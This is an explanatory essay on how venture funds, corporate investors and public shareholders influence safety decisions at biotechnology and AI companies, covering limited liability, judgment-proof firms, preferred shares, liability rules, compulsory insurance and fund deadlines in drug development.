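# How Investors in Biotechnology and AI Affect the Governance of Long-Term Risk

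## How biotechnology and AI companies are financed

Biotechnology companies turn living cells, genes and proteins into drugs, vaccines and laboratory tools. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies train software on large amounts of data to write, program or analyse. Both spend heavily, often long before they make a profit, and private investors supply most of the money. Venture capital funds usually invest first, followed by hedge funds, large corporations and stock-market shareholders. These investors have some say in how fast a company moves and how much risk it accepts. Those decisions concern the public more than they do in most industries, because an engineered pathogen or a powerful AI system could harm people who never dealt with the company.

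### The path of a dollar

A venture capital fund is a pool of money, usually with a life of about ten years, that buys stakes in young private companies and must sell them to repay its backers. The backers, or limited partners, are mostly pension funds, endowments and other institutions. The managers, or general partners, choose the companies. Backers commit a sum to the fund, and the managers call for it in instalments as they find companies to invest in.

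A venture fund might, for example, raise $100 million. That is a little below the 2025 US average of $127 million, though the median was only about $26 million, according to the American venture capital trade association (NVCA, 2026). Managers commonly charge around 2% a year, so over ten years they would take about $20 million in fees and invest the other $80 million. In this example, they invest $4 million in each of twenty start-ups and receive a fifth of each company's shares.

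In a funding round, a company sells new shares to investors at an agreed price. The earliest round is called the seed round, and later ones are called Series A, B, C and so on. Each round reduces the percentage of the company that earlier shareholders own, so a fund that bought a fifth may own a tenth after the later rounds. The investor who leads a round commonly takes a seat on the board of directors, which hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the budget. Investors also negotiate for the right to veto a sale of the company, and for preferred shares, which repay them before founders and staff if the company is sold at a low price. A venture capitalist on the board therefore learns of a delayed trial or a postponed launch before the public does, and votes on the budget that has to cover the delay.

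The fund recovers its money when it sells its stake (the "exit"), usually through a takeover or a stock-market listing. The twenty start-ups in the example end as follows.

| Start-ups | Return on each $4 million | Proceeds to the fund |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 times | $200 million |
| 4 | 5 times | $80 million |
| 5 | money back | $20 million |
| 10 | nothing | $0 |

The limited partners first get back their $100 million. The remaining $200 million is profit. The managers commonly keep a fifth of it, or $40 million, and the limited partners receive the other $160 million, so the pension fund gets back $2.60 for each dollar it invested.

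In the example, one company in twenty supplied two thirds of the proceeds. Investors call this pattern power-law returns, and the real market is even more lopsided. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated that three stock market listings would together generate more value than all exits of US venture-backed companies since 2000. These were the June 2026 listing of the rocket and AI company SpaceX and the listings then expected from the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI. Many funds will receive nothing from any of the three. A fund manager in such a market gains more from one enormous success than from preventing several ordinary failures.

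Exits also take a long time. NVCA found that US companies that listed in 2025 did so a median of 7.85 years after their first venture round. That uses up most of a ten-year fund's life and puts its managers under pressure as the end approaches. Funds can run longer, though. A director of the J. Paul Getty Trust told NVCA that the trust's portfolio included funds that were 15, 18 and 20 years old. Only 18 companies went public in the third quarter of 2026, while 992 private companies worth over $1 billion each were still waiting to, according to PitchBook-NVCA data in National Law Review's *Q3 2026* (2026).

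### Who comes in later

Some of the money counted as venture capital now comes from investors other than venture funds. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) estimates that hedge funds, sovereign wealth funds, corporations and endowments investing directly supplied a quarter to a third of the money US venture-backed companies raised in 2025. These investors concentrate on the largest deals. Rounds that included them made up about 30% of all deals and 83% of all the money raised.

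A hedge fund is a lightly regulated fund that may trade a company's shares, bet against them or campaign for changes at the company. Hedge funds mostly deal in listed shares, but some buy private stakes shortly before a listing. Private equity firms buy controlling stakes in established companies, often with borrowed money, to resell them within several years. This approach rarely suits a laboratory with no earnings to borrow against, and it matters more for mature drug makers, contract manufacturers and data centres. US private equity deals across all industries totalled $230.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to PitchBook data reported in National Law Review's *An Early Look at Q3 2026 PE Activity* (2026).

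Corporate investors often want something besides a return on their shares. A drug company may invest in a start-up to be the first to evaluate its molecule. In AI, the investor is often also a supplier. According to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, with $20 billion of it dependent on milestones, and Anthropic committed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years. A contract that obliges an AI company to pay for chips or data-centre capacity over several years is called a compute commitment. It lets Amazon earn money from Anthropic's use of computers even if the shares do poorly. Amazon does not necessarily get votes with its investment. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, quotes Amazon's accounts, which describe a holding of nonvoting preferred stock. A corporate investor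 that has influence without votes probably gets it through the supply contract.

A company gains public shareholders when it lists on a stock exchange. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 with an offering of 980 million shares at $83 each. About 956 million of these were new, so roughly $79.4 billion of the $81.3 billion raised went to the company, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported. A listing can therefore let early investors sell their shares and also be the largest funding round a company ever holds. Drug start-ups also use listings to pay for trials, on a far smaller scale.

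### A drug start-up and an AI developer

A drug start-up typically begins with a molecule, which it tests in cells and animals, then in a small group of people for safety, then in larger groups to learn whether it works. It may not sell the drug until a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration approves it. This often takes ten years or more, and most candidates fail. Investors release money in stages because each trial result changes what the company is worth. An early fund can therefore profit before the drug goes on sale, provided that the next investor believes the data.

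An AI developer can sell a model soon after training it. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. Anthropic spent about $14 billion on infrastructure and computing power over the same nine months, based on figures in Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). Larger payments are still to come. Besides the Amazon contract, InterCapital lists a contract with SpaceX at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, which either side can end with 90 days' notice.

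The United States also requires approval before a drug is sold but has no general equivalent for AI models, and PitchBook notes that the Trump administration has favoured voluntary coordination over licensing. In September 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, argued for international safety standards as long as they require no approval before release, according to the Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026). However, while drug trials protect the people who take the drug, they offer little protection against a pathogen that escapes from a laboratory or a customer who misuses synthetic DNA.

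AI companies now raise far more venture capital than life-science companies. By NVCA's count, US life-science companies raised $37.3 billion in 2025, including $17.4 billion for drug discovery, while AI companies raised $222 billion. NVCA also puts AI at 65.4% of a $320 billion total, which would be $209 billion, but either figure is more than five times the life-science sum. Life sciences had their lowest share on record, 11.6%, mostly because AI investment had made the total so much larger. Without the largest AI rounds, their share would be about 20%, close to its historical average.

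The gap has since widened. AI companies raised $355.9 billion of the $412.7 billion that PitchBook counted in US venture deals in the first half of 2026. By then OpenAI had raised $181.9 billion in total and Anthropic $124.3 billion, each more than three times what all US life sciences companies raised in 2025. Worldwide, the research firm CB Insights counted $698.3 billion of venture investment in the first three quarters of 2026, $495.5 billion of it in AI, according to Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026).

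These AI totals overstate the amount of new money. Investors had already promised $15 billion of the $65 billion that Anthropic announced in its May round. Cloud companies also invest in developers and then receive much of the money back as payment for computing. NVCA cites industry estimates that up to 30% of AI deal value involves some version of this arrangement.

### What there is to govern

Long-term risk governance means the rules and practices, inside and outside companies, that limit rare, severe or delayed harms. One example in biotechnology is synthesis screening, in which makers of synthetic DNA check each order and customer to keep dangerous sequences from being misused. The best-known scheme, run by an industry consortium, is largely voluntary and covers only around 80% of orders, according to *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* (Nathan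 and Hyams, 2022).

The nearest counterpart in AI is the frontier safety framework, a developer's own policy on which safeguards it will apply when a model has certain dangerous capabilities. A developer might promise to tighten its security before releasing a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Such a promise is a voluntary commitment if no law requires the company to make or keep it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made another on the day of the listing, when he promised that the company would take as long as necessary over training and deployment. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", he said, as Hindustan Times reported.

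### Impatience and unpaid harm

Critics accuse investors of weakening such safeguards, and the accusation usually mixes two separate charges.

A fund that must sell its stake within a few years may prefer a smaller gain now to a larger one later. It may then press a company to cut short a slow safety test, even when finishing the test would save the company more in lawsuits and lost customers than it cost. A more patient owner would finish the test. The magazine Exame sees the same impatience in AI. Banks preparing Anthropic's listing worked with revenue projections of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, which Exame thinks the company can meet only by quickly releasing ever more capable models. But Exame infers this pressure from a valuation and does not identify a decision that investors changed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in the same month that his company felt no pressure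 to list and would not do so in 2026.

An investor in drug discovery who can sell after the next trial result does not need to wait for the drug. So the $17.4 billion a year that goes into the field is evidence that investors will fund long projects, but not that they will hold their investments to the end.

The other criticism is that investors do not pay for harm to people outside the transaction, a cost economists call an externality. For example, an endowment might plan to hold a company's shares for a century. If the company causes a pandemic, the endowment can lose its whole investment, but limited liability protects its other assets, and the sick and the bereaved bear the remaining cost. Even a patient endowment therefore has reason to accept more danger than the public would.

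In the ImpactAlpha article *With oversight lagging, biotech VCs must lead on safety*, Aparupa Sengupta and Helia Samani of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, concede that investors may not be liable by default but argue that they still face lawsuits and lasting damage to their reputation. They cite *Caremark*, a US case on directors' duty to set up systems for monitoring legal compliance. The threat from *Caremark* is limited because directors owe that duty to the company and its shareholders, so a successful claim does not compensate members of the public who fall ill.

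Investors' impatience and the harm they don't pay for require different remedies. Longer-lived funds, or owners who cannot easily sell, might cure impatience, but they would not change how an endowment with a century-long horizon behaves. Unpaid harm calls for liability, compulsory insurance or a legal check before the dangerous act. Liability may do little to restrain a fund that expects to sell before any claim arrives, unless the buyer foresees the claim and pays less for the shares. If an investor would have made the same decision even if forbidden ever to sell, impatience did not cause that decision.

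### The Warwick interviews

Both charges appear in the study by Nathan and Hyams, who work on politics at the University of Warwick. They interviewed fifteen researchers and technologists, about half in AI and half in biotechnology, for thirty to eighty minutes each. Four fifths of the interviewees worked in the United States, and many were very senior. Nathan and Hyams found some of them through their own contacts and do not claim that the group is representative. They submitted the paper in January 2021, before AI investment reached its present scale.

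The interviewees mostly saw economic incentives as the main force shaping research culture. Several said that technical work pays best, which draws able people away from policy, and one described a drain of talent from Washington to California. They viewed academic incentives more favorably, because scientists who break the rules lose funding, but were divided over private-sector incentives. An AI researcher said that self-governance seemed to be the only form of regulation happening, and a biologist complained that his field could not get anyone else to govern it.

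The most revealing disagreement among interviewees was about DNA synthesis. One argued that companies already have a financial reason to be careful, because a company would be ruined if people saw it as responsible for selling the DNA behind a lethal outbreak. Another, who had helped to set up the screening consortium, recalled having to overcome opposition from people who believed that a firm would bear no responsibility if it sold smallpox to a client who then released it. Even if the first interviewee is right, a company can lose no more than it is worth, so it would not pay for any harm beyond that amount.

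Nathan and Hyams recommend addressing the incentives towards short-termism in technology development, but their interviews are weak evidence that investors in particular are to blame. They asked about the governance of catastrophic risk in general, and they recorded what scientists believe about incentives, which may differ from what incentives actually do. They also found that many researchers have a strong motive unrelated to finance, in that they pursue problems that fascinate them and find policy boring or distressing. Nathan and Hyams also suspect that talking about incentives lets scientists shift responsibility for their own practices.

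## Why investors accept more danger than the public would

A company considering a safeguard compares the cost with the losses the safeguard would prevent, but it counts only its own losses. If an accident would do $500 billion of damage and the company is worth $10 billion, its owners can lose no more than $10 billion. The victims bear the remaining $490 billion.

Let c be the cost of the safeguard, Δp the fall in the probability of the accident, H the harm and W the most the company can lose. An owner who cares only about money buys the safeguard only if

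c < Δp × min(H, W)

where min(H, W) means the smaller of the two. The public would want it whenever c is below Δp × H. The two tests agree as long as the company could pay for the whole harm.

Suppose the safeguard costs $100 million and cuts the chance of the accident from 2% to 1.5%. Society's expected loss falls by 0.5% of $500 billion, or $2.5 billion, which is 25 times the cost of the safeguard. The company's expected loss falls by 0.5% of $10 billion, or $50 million, which is half of what it would spend.

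Even a patient investor would decline the safeguard in this example. If the endowment from the previous section owns a tenth of the company, its share of the safeguard's cost is $10 million and its share of the avoided loss is $5 million. An investor who plans to sell next year has a further reason to decline, because buyers may not notice the safeguard and so may not pay more for the shares.

The company's size does matter.

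| What the company can lose | Most it would pay for this safeguard |
|---|---|
| $30 million (a young biotechnology company, say) | $150,000 |
| $10 billion | $50 million |
| $20 billion | $100 million |
| $500 billion or more | $2.5 billion |

A company worth about $2 trillion, as Anthropic was when it listed, belongs in the last row. It would buy the safeguard if it expected to pay for the accident. But the safeguard would again be worth less to the company than to the public if the harm were larger, such as a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, which cost the world many trillions of dollars. The same is true if the company expected to escape blame. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate injurers who cannot pay from injurers who escape detection, two groups that earlier writers had treated as one. If victims had one chance in a hundred of proving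 who caused the accident, the safeguard would save even the $2 trillion company only $25 million in expected liability. This could happen with an engineered pathogen, because investigators may never establish its origin.

### Judgment-proof companies

The standard treatment of this gap is Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), which calls an injurer judgment-proof if it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. Shavell points out that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that costs $100,000 the same as one that costs $30,000.

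*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) models an injurer who chooses how much to spend on care, where each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. The injurer's total cost is x + p(x) × min(y, h), where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of harm at that level of care, y is the injurer's assets and h is the harm. The cost to society is x + p(x) × h, which is lowest when the last dollar spent on care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. For a company with $10 billion in assets that could do $500 billion of harm, that last dollar reduces its own expected loss by only two cents, so it stops spending much earlier.

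The same shortfall distorts decisions about whether to start a dangerous activity and how carefully to run it. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million of assets that is thinking of building a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on safety.

Judgment-proof companies have little reason to insure themselves voluntarily, either. If the $10 billion company bought full cover for a $500 billion accident, 98% of the premium would pay for losses it could otherwise leave to the victims. Shavell shows that a judgment-proof injurer who is indifferent to risk never buys such cover. A company whose shareholders spread their money over hundreds of investments is nearly indifferent to risk.

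Shavell treats care as effort, but most safeguards cost money. If an accident bankrupts the company, victims can't claim the money it has already spent on safeguards, so safeguards cost the owners slightly less than their price. The difference is small when accidents are rare. In the example, the company would have lost the $100 million anyway in 1.5% of cases, so the effective cost is $98.5 million.

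### Twenty long shots

Any company with limited assets can be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes, whether or not it has venture funding. Venture-backed companies also have investors who favor extreme outcomes.

A company might have a choice between two strategies. One is certain to triple its investors' money. The other has a 5% chance of returning 100 times their money and otherwise returns nothing, so on average it returns five times their money.

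The fund in the previous section held twenty stakes of $4 million each. If all twenty companies triple their investors' money, the fund collects $240 million and the managers receive $28 million, a fifth of the profit. If all twenty gamble and their results are independent, the fund collects $400 million on average and the managers' share averages about $67 million. There is a 36% chance that every company fails. In that case the managers get no share of profit, but they keep their fees and do not repay the limited partners' losses. A pension fund with money in dozens of venture funds can also tolerate that result.

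A founder has only one company. In *Risk-Seeking Governance*, a law review article about how venture capitalists influence start-ups, Broughman and Wansley (2023) represent a founder's caution by the square root of wealth, so that each extra dollar matters less than the last. A certain tripling of the founder's stake then scores √3, or about 1.73, while a 5% chance of multiplying it by 100 scores 0.05 × √100, or 0.5. A certain payment of a quarter of the present stake also scores 0.5, so the founder would give up the gamble for that amount, while a fully diversified investor would value the gamble at five times the stake.

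Financial risk does not in itself endanger the public. A drug start-up that bets everything on an unusual molecule may well lose all its investors' money, but it endangers hardly anyone outside its trials. The problem is that in the 95% of cases in which the company fails, the fund gets nothing back whether the company fails quietly or releases a pathogen.

Suppose a slow safety review would lower the chance of the hundredfold success from 5% to 4.9%. The expected cost to the fund is a tenth of its stake, or $400,000. If the review only prevents disasters at companies that would have failed anyway, the fund saves nothing. The fund has a reason to pay for the review only where a disaster would ruin a company that would otherwise succeed.

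### How a cautious founder comes to gamble

So the investors want a gamble that the founder would refuse. They could back only unusually bold founders, but Broughman and Wansley argue that this would exclude too many promising companies. The investors also cannot write the risky strategy into the contract, because at the time of signing nobody can describe it precisely enough for a court to enforce, so they have to make the founder want to take the gamble.

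In Broughman and Wansley's worked example, a start-up needs $20 million, which investors supply in two rounds. Its success depends on two events, each equally likely to go well or badly. The founder chooses between a safe strategy and a risky one. The first two rows below show the company's value in millions of dollars. The last two show what remains for the founder and investors to share after the investors take back their $20 million.

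| | Both go badly | Only the second goes well | Only the first goes well | Both go well | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe strategy | 12 | 25 | 20 | 75 | 33 |
| Risky strategy | 0 | 50 | 0 | 150 | 50 |
| Safe, after repayment | 0 | 5 | 0 | 55 | 15 |
| Risky, after repayment | 0 | 30 | 0 | 130 | 40 |

If the founder and investors all hold ordinary shares, the founder prefers the safe strategy, which pays something in every case. But venture capitalists usually take preferred shares, which repay them first. The safe strategy then leaves nothing to share in two of the four cases. The risky strategy leaves at least as much as the safe one in all four, so even a very cautious founder has reason to choose the risky one.

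But preferred shares also expose the founder to more risk, so the founder might refuse the deal at the outset. Broughman and Wansley calculate that the founder's shares under the risky strategy are worth $30 million on average, but that the founder would exchange them for a certain $12.75 million. The investors therefore offer to buy $2 million of the founder's shares in the next funding round if the first event goes well. This leaves the founder's average payout unchanged but raises the value the founder puts on the whole deal by almost $2.5 million, from $14.74 million to $17.20 million. (Both totals include $2 million for the pleasure of running the company.)

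Investors can also promise to keep a struggling founder on as chief executive, or to find a new job for one who fails. In return, the founder pursues the risky strategy. Investors cannot easily put such promises in a contract, so founders rely on their reputation for keeping them. A fund that breaks them will have trouble attracting the next founder. The public and employees who hold shares take no part in this bargain but bear some of the risk.

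Broughman and Wansley present several kinds of evidence, starting with data showing that returns are lopsided. Chris Dixon of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz shared data from one large backer of venture funds, in which about 6% of investments produced about 60% of returns. The most successful funds had more money-losing investments than other funds did.

Venture capitalists also have less control over founders than they used to. They controlled 37.3% of boards after the Series A round in 2002 and 10.1% in 2017. A study from the mid-1990s found that 40% of founding chief executives lost the job within forty months. Among companies that first raised venture capital between 2004 and 2014, about 15% replaced the founder with an outsider within four years.

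Investors' private advice to founders is harder to document, so Broughman and Wansley use what venture capitalists say in public. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who became a venture capitalist, tells start-ups to launch products that embarrass them and to "let fires burn" unless a fire threatens the company's survival, but he accepts that synthetic biology needs tighter risk management. At Zenefits, an insurance start-up, the chief executive planned to hire 20 sales staff by the end of 2014, and the venture capitalist on his board told him to aim for five times as many. Zenefits let staff sell insurance without licences. The account documents the investor's demand for growth but doesn't show that he asked for unlicensed sales.

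The sale of Good Technology, which made security software for mobile devices, is better evidence that investors changed a decision. In March 2015 the company was short of cash and received an offer of $825 million. The board expected a stock-market listing to value it at $1 billion or more and turned the offer down. Results then disappointed and the board postponed the listing. One director urged a quick sale, but a venture capitalist on the board said he would not sell for less than $1.5 billion. Good Technology sold for $425 million that September, and holders of ordinary shares received only $40 million. They sued, and the case settled for $52 million before trial. Even here, though, shareholders bore the losses, and none of Broughman and Wansley's examples involves a catastrophe.

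The decline in investors' control is also ambiguous evidence. A founder whom investors cannot dismiss is free to turn down a gamble. Venture capitalists may have become lenient because they were competing for too few good companies, not because they wanted founders to take more risk. Broughman and Wansley accept that competition explains part of the change, but they think it doesn't explain why a fund would give up control rights when it could pay a higher price to win the deal. They argue that early cash and job security relieve the founder of some of the risk, whereas a higher price leaves the founder bearing more of it.

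AI founders may need little persuasion from investors to accept more danger, because competition between developers can push them the same way.

### Who might object

Older academic work on venture capital is more reassuring. From 1990 onwards, William Sahlman, Paul Gompers and Josh Lerner described venture capitalists as monitors, and Ronald Gilson brought the idea into legal scholarship in 2003. A founder knows more about the company than its investors do and may waste their money. Investors therefore release funds in stages, pay the founder mainly in shares, and sit on the board so they can detect trouble and replace a bad chief executive. Sahlman and Gilson recognized that founders' shares could encourage excessive risk, but expected monitoring to prevent it.

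Monitoring of this kind can stop fraud, and it might have helped at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose venture investors did not take board seats. But it depends on the investor staying interested in the company. A venture capitalist on the board of the software company Trados, who had given up hope of a big success, told his partners, "I am not spending a lot of time on this investment", even though the company had just had its most profitable quarter.

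An attentive monitor on the board of the $10 billion company protects only that $10 billion. Even with perfect information and complete control, the monitor would approve spending no more than $50 million on the safeguard, because the other $2.45 billion of benefit goes to people the monitor doesn't represent. A good monitor is still useful for correcting a founder who is careless with the company's own money.

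Reputation is a more promising restraint. A company that causes a disaster may lose its customers, staff and licences, as one of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees argued about firms that make DNA. These losses can far exceed any court award, and they can happen without a trial. For a company with valuable future business, they make up most of W. But they cannot exceed W, because once the company is worthless, its owners lose nothing more from a worse reputation.

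Concern for reputation also protects some victims better than others. Shavell notes that firms have a motive to make products safer for their own customers, who will pay more for safer products if they know about the risk. That motive does not extend to people who catch an escaped pathogen, because they are not customers. If the public blames the whole industry, careful competitors lose business too, so the company that caused the disaster bears only part of the commercial damage. Venture funds may also care most about their reputation among founders, which, according to Broughman and Wansley, they improve by being lenient.

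One remaining argument is that big investors own a slice of the whole market, so they would suffer from a catastrophe wherever it began. Diversifying can protect an investor against the failure of one start-up, but not against a pandemic, which damages airlines, shops and banks at once.

An initial calculation supports this argument. Suppose an index fund owns 5% of every listed company, including the dangerous one, and $100 billion of the harm would fall on the other companies. The fund's share of the safeguard's cost is $5 million. Its share of the avoided loss is 5% of 0.5% of $110 billion, or $27.5 million. The fund should therefore want the safeguard, and the same holds whenever the other companies stand to lose more than $10 billion.

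Even an owner of the whole market would want less safety than the public. The safeguard is worth $2.5 billion to society, but all the shareholders together would pay at most $550 million for it, because much of the harm from deaths and illness doesn't affect share prices. Such an owner also profits when a new drug or AI model makes other companies more productive, so it may push for faster development.

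The bigger weakness is that the fund's manager has little reason to act. A manager who charges 0.05% a year would earn less than $14,000 a year on the $27.5 million, which wouldn't pay for one analyst to study the safeguard. An ordinary index fund also usually has no shares to vote before a company lists. Pension funds do invest earlier, as limited partners in venture funds, and many have holdings across nearly the whole market. But they leave decisions about start-ups to the venture funds' managers, who take a fifth of the profits and bear none of the pension funds' losses elsewhere. Pension funds could demand safety conditions before committing money to a venture fund, and the argument would be much stronger if they commonly did.

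### Liability and compulsory insurance

If companies neglect harm because they do not pay for it, the obvious remedy is to make them pay. The law does this mainly through strict liability, under which a company pays whenever it causes harm, and negligence, under which it pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have.

The liability rule can determine whether a judgment-proof company buys the safeguard. Under strict liability, the $10 billion company faces an expected loss of $200 million without the safeguard. With it, the total is $250 million, made up of a $150 million expected loss and the safeguard's $100 million cost, so the company declines. Under negligence, if courts treat the safeguard as part of due care, the company can spend $100 million and owe nothing even if the accident happens. That is less than the $200 million expected loss, so it buys the safeguard.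 Shavell therefore finds the judgment-proof problem less pronounced under negligence. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* revisits his model and reaches the opposite ranking for care that costs money, so negligence is not always the better rule.

Under a negligence rule, a court must also determine what due care is, which is difficult when an industry has not settled its own standards. A company that meets the standard pays nothing for the remaining 1.5% risk, which is $7.5 billion of expected harm, so it may go ahead with a project whose benefits are smaller than that harm.

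The European Union has chosen strict liability for defective products. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must still show that a defect caused their harm, and they cannot collect more than the developer has. The European Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability, but withdrew it in 2025.

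The American legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages in small accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, so that developers pay for the danger while they still have the money. This avoids the limit on W if small accidents happen before a catastrophe and courts can tell how close they came to becoming one.

Another possibility is to extend liability to the investors. Shavell expects this to reduce risk to the extent that the people newly liable have assets at stake and can control the company. In venture capital, the general partners sit on the board but may have modest assets, while the pension funds behind them have large assets but no say in how the company is run. Broughman and Wansley, quoted in Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Have Venture Capitalists Become So Founder-Friendly?*, doubt that any simple policy could keep the strengths of risk-seeking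 governance while curbing its excesses.

Compulsory insurance looks better in theory. Suppose the law required the $10 billion company to carry $20 billion of cover. If the yearly risk is 2% without the safeguard and 1.5% with it, an insurer that could check for the safeguard would charge $400 million a year without it and $300 million with it. The saving alone would pay for the safeguard. With cover for the full $500 billion, the safeguard would cut the premium from $10 billion to $7.5 billion, making it worth as much to the company as to society. A $7.5 billion premium would probably stop the project, which is the right result if the project's benefits are worth less than its expected harm.

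If the insurer cannot check whether the company has the safeguard, insurance lowers the safeguard's value to the company instead of raising it. The company pays $400 million for its $20 billion of cover either way, which leaves it with $9.6 billion to lose instead of $10 billion. The safeguard is then worth $48 million to it, slightly less than before. With full cover, it would have no reason to take care. An insurer can inspect a laboratory's air filters, but it would find it much harder to judge whether a developer's tests would reveal a dangerous ability in an AI model.

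Shavell finds that when insurers cannot observe how careful a company is, requiring a minimum level of assets may be better than requiring insurance, because it does not weaken the incentive to be careful. But such a rule excludes small companies even when their work is worth the risk. A requirement of $500 billion would limit dangerous research to a few very large companies.

Insurers can be judgment-proof as well. An insurer with $20 billion of capital cannot pay a $500 billion claim, so it has little reason to charge for losses it could not pay. Insurers also rely on past claims to set prices, and there are none for an AI catastrophe or an engineered pandemic. A pandemic would bring claims on life, health and travel policies at the same time, while the insurer's investments were falling.

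Nuclear power shows how much harm a compulsory scheme may cover. US reactor operators must buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, about 3% of the harm in the example. A government could promise to pay the rest, but this would bring back the original problem unless the government charged dangerous companies more. Shavell points to research on banks, which have an incentive to make risky loans if the government insures their deposits at a price that doesn't depend on their risk.

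Criminal penalties can deter a manager whose company has nothing left to lose, although prison is an expensive way to enforce care. Direct safety regulation does not depend on the company's wealth, so a regulator that knew about the $100 million safeguard could require it. However, regulation does not make the company pay for the harm that remains, and its effectiveness depends on how well the regulator understands the technology.

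## How venture fund deadlines affect drug development

Developing a drug can take up the ten-year life of a venture fund. *How Does VC Specialization Backfire in Startup Experimentation?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts clinical development at five to more than twenty years, with a median of over eight. A fund that invests in its third year, before human trials begin, will often have to sell its stake before anyone knows whether the drug works.

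Critics blame this mismatch for too little long-term research, poor decisions about which trials to continue, and harm to patients. They often treat these as a single complaint, but each claim needs its own evidence.

### The price of two more years

Backers often judge a fund by its internal rate of return, the yearly rate implied by the size and dates of its payments. For a fund that pays for a stake once and sells it once, the rate is

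(sale price ÷ purchase price)^(1/years) − 1

Suppose the fund sells a $4 million stake for $20 million, five times what it paid.

| Years until the sale | Yearly return | Value today of $1 due then, at a required return of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 124% | 59 cents |
| 4 | 50% | 35 cents |
| 6 | 31% | 21 cents |
| 8 | 22% | 12 cents |
| 10 | 17% | 7 cents |

The profit is $16 million in every row, but a trial that delays the sale from year four to year six cuts the yearly return from about 50% to 31%. To keep earning 50% a year, the fund would have to sell the stake for about $45 million.

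The managers' fifth of the profit is $3.2 million whether the sale comes early or late, so the delay costs them little directly, but it hurts them when they ask backers for money for the next fund. A manager who wants a high yearly return may even prefer a smaller profit. Selling the stake for $12 million after two years returns 73% a year, a higher rate than selling it for $20 million after four. The backers are worse off with the earlier sale unless they can earn at least 29% a year on the $12 million over the next two years.

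Young venture firms have the greatest need to establish a reputation. In *Grandstanding in the venture capital industry*, Gompers (1996) studied 433 stock-market listings. Companies backed by young venture firms were younger when they listed than those backed by older firms, and they sold their shares further below the price the market then paid. The young firms had sat on the boards for less time and held smaller stakes. They also timed listings to come before or while they were raising their next fund. A larger discount costs existing shareholders money, so these managers seem to have built their reputation partly at their own investors' expense.

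*Venture Capital and Underpricing* (Pinheiro, 2008) offers a more innocent explanation. In its account, a venture firm has too few people to look after many companies at once, so it takes one public to make room for the next. Such a firm might well raise a new fund at the same time, so the timing alone can't show which explanation is right. The 433 listings also weren't a sample of drug companies.

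The last column of the table applies to losses as well as profits. At a required return of 30%, a dollar lost ten years from now counts as about 7 cents today, compared with 61 cents at 5%. The safeguard in the previous section reduced a $10 billion company's expected loss by $50 million. If the accident could happen only ten years from now, an owner who requires a 30% annual return would value that reduction at $3.6 million.

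The 7-cent figure probably overstates how impatient investors are. They ask for a 30% return partly to make up for the companies that fail. An investor who has already allowed for failure in the forecast should discount at a lower rate. At 15%, the same loss counts for 25 cents.

### Slow research

*Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms* (Barrot, 2014) argues that a fund's ten-year limit can matter because the buyer of its stake knows less than the fund does. If both knew the same, a fund that ran out of time could sell its stake in a half-tested drug to someone with more time, at a price that reflects what the drug will probably be worth, and the limit need not matter.

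A drug might be worth $200 million if it works and nothing if it fails. The company's insiders, who have seen all the laboratory data, think it has a 50% chance of working, while outsiders assume 20%. The insiders therefore value the company at $100 million, but buyers will pay only $40 million until a trial shows whether the drug works. A fund with three years left can wait for a two-year trial. If the trial takes five years, the fund has to sell at a discount or avoid investing in such drugs in the first place.

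In a 2017 *Management Science* article, Barrot compared 3,435 funds of different ages that invested between 1980 and 2010, and also followed each fund as it aged. Funds past their third year chose companies that were 3.5 years older than the ones new funds chose and had completed half a funding round more, on average. He found no such shift among corporate venture funds or among evergreen funds, which reinvest their proceeds and have no closing date. That comparison is the best reason to think the deadline itself causes the shift, because managers of evergreen funds also grow older but don't move toward older companies.

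Money for venture funds arrives in waves, so young companies can't always turn to new funds as old ones close. Barrot found that when the average fund had less time left, the companies receiving their first venture money were older. This effect was weaker in hot markets, when companies could go public sooner.

The funds Barrot studied invested in every industry. For drugs, he cites a 2011 NVCA survey in which close to 40% of venture firms said they had moved money away from companies working on diseases such as diabetes and cancer because of the length of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) approval process. The NVCA is a trade association whose members would gain from faster approval, so their answers deserve some caution.

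Patent law can also discourage long trials, even when a company's owners face no deadline to sell. Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams (2015) found that companies ran fewer trials on cancers with longer survival times, where it takes longer to learn whether a drug extends life. If a company files a 20-year patent when trials begin and gets no extension, an eight-year trial leaves twelve years of protected sales, while a fifteen-year trial leaves only five.

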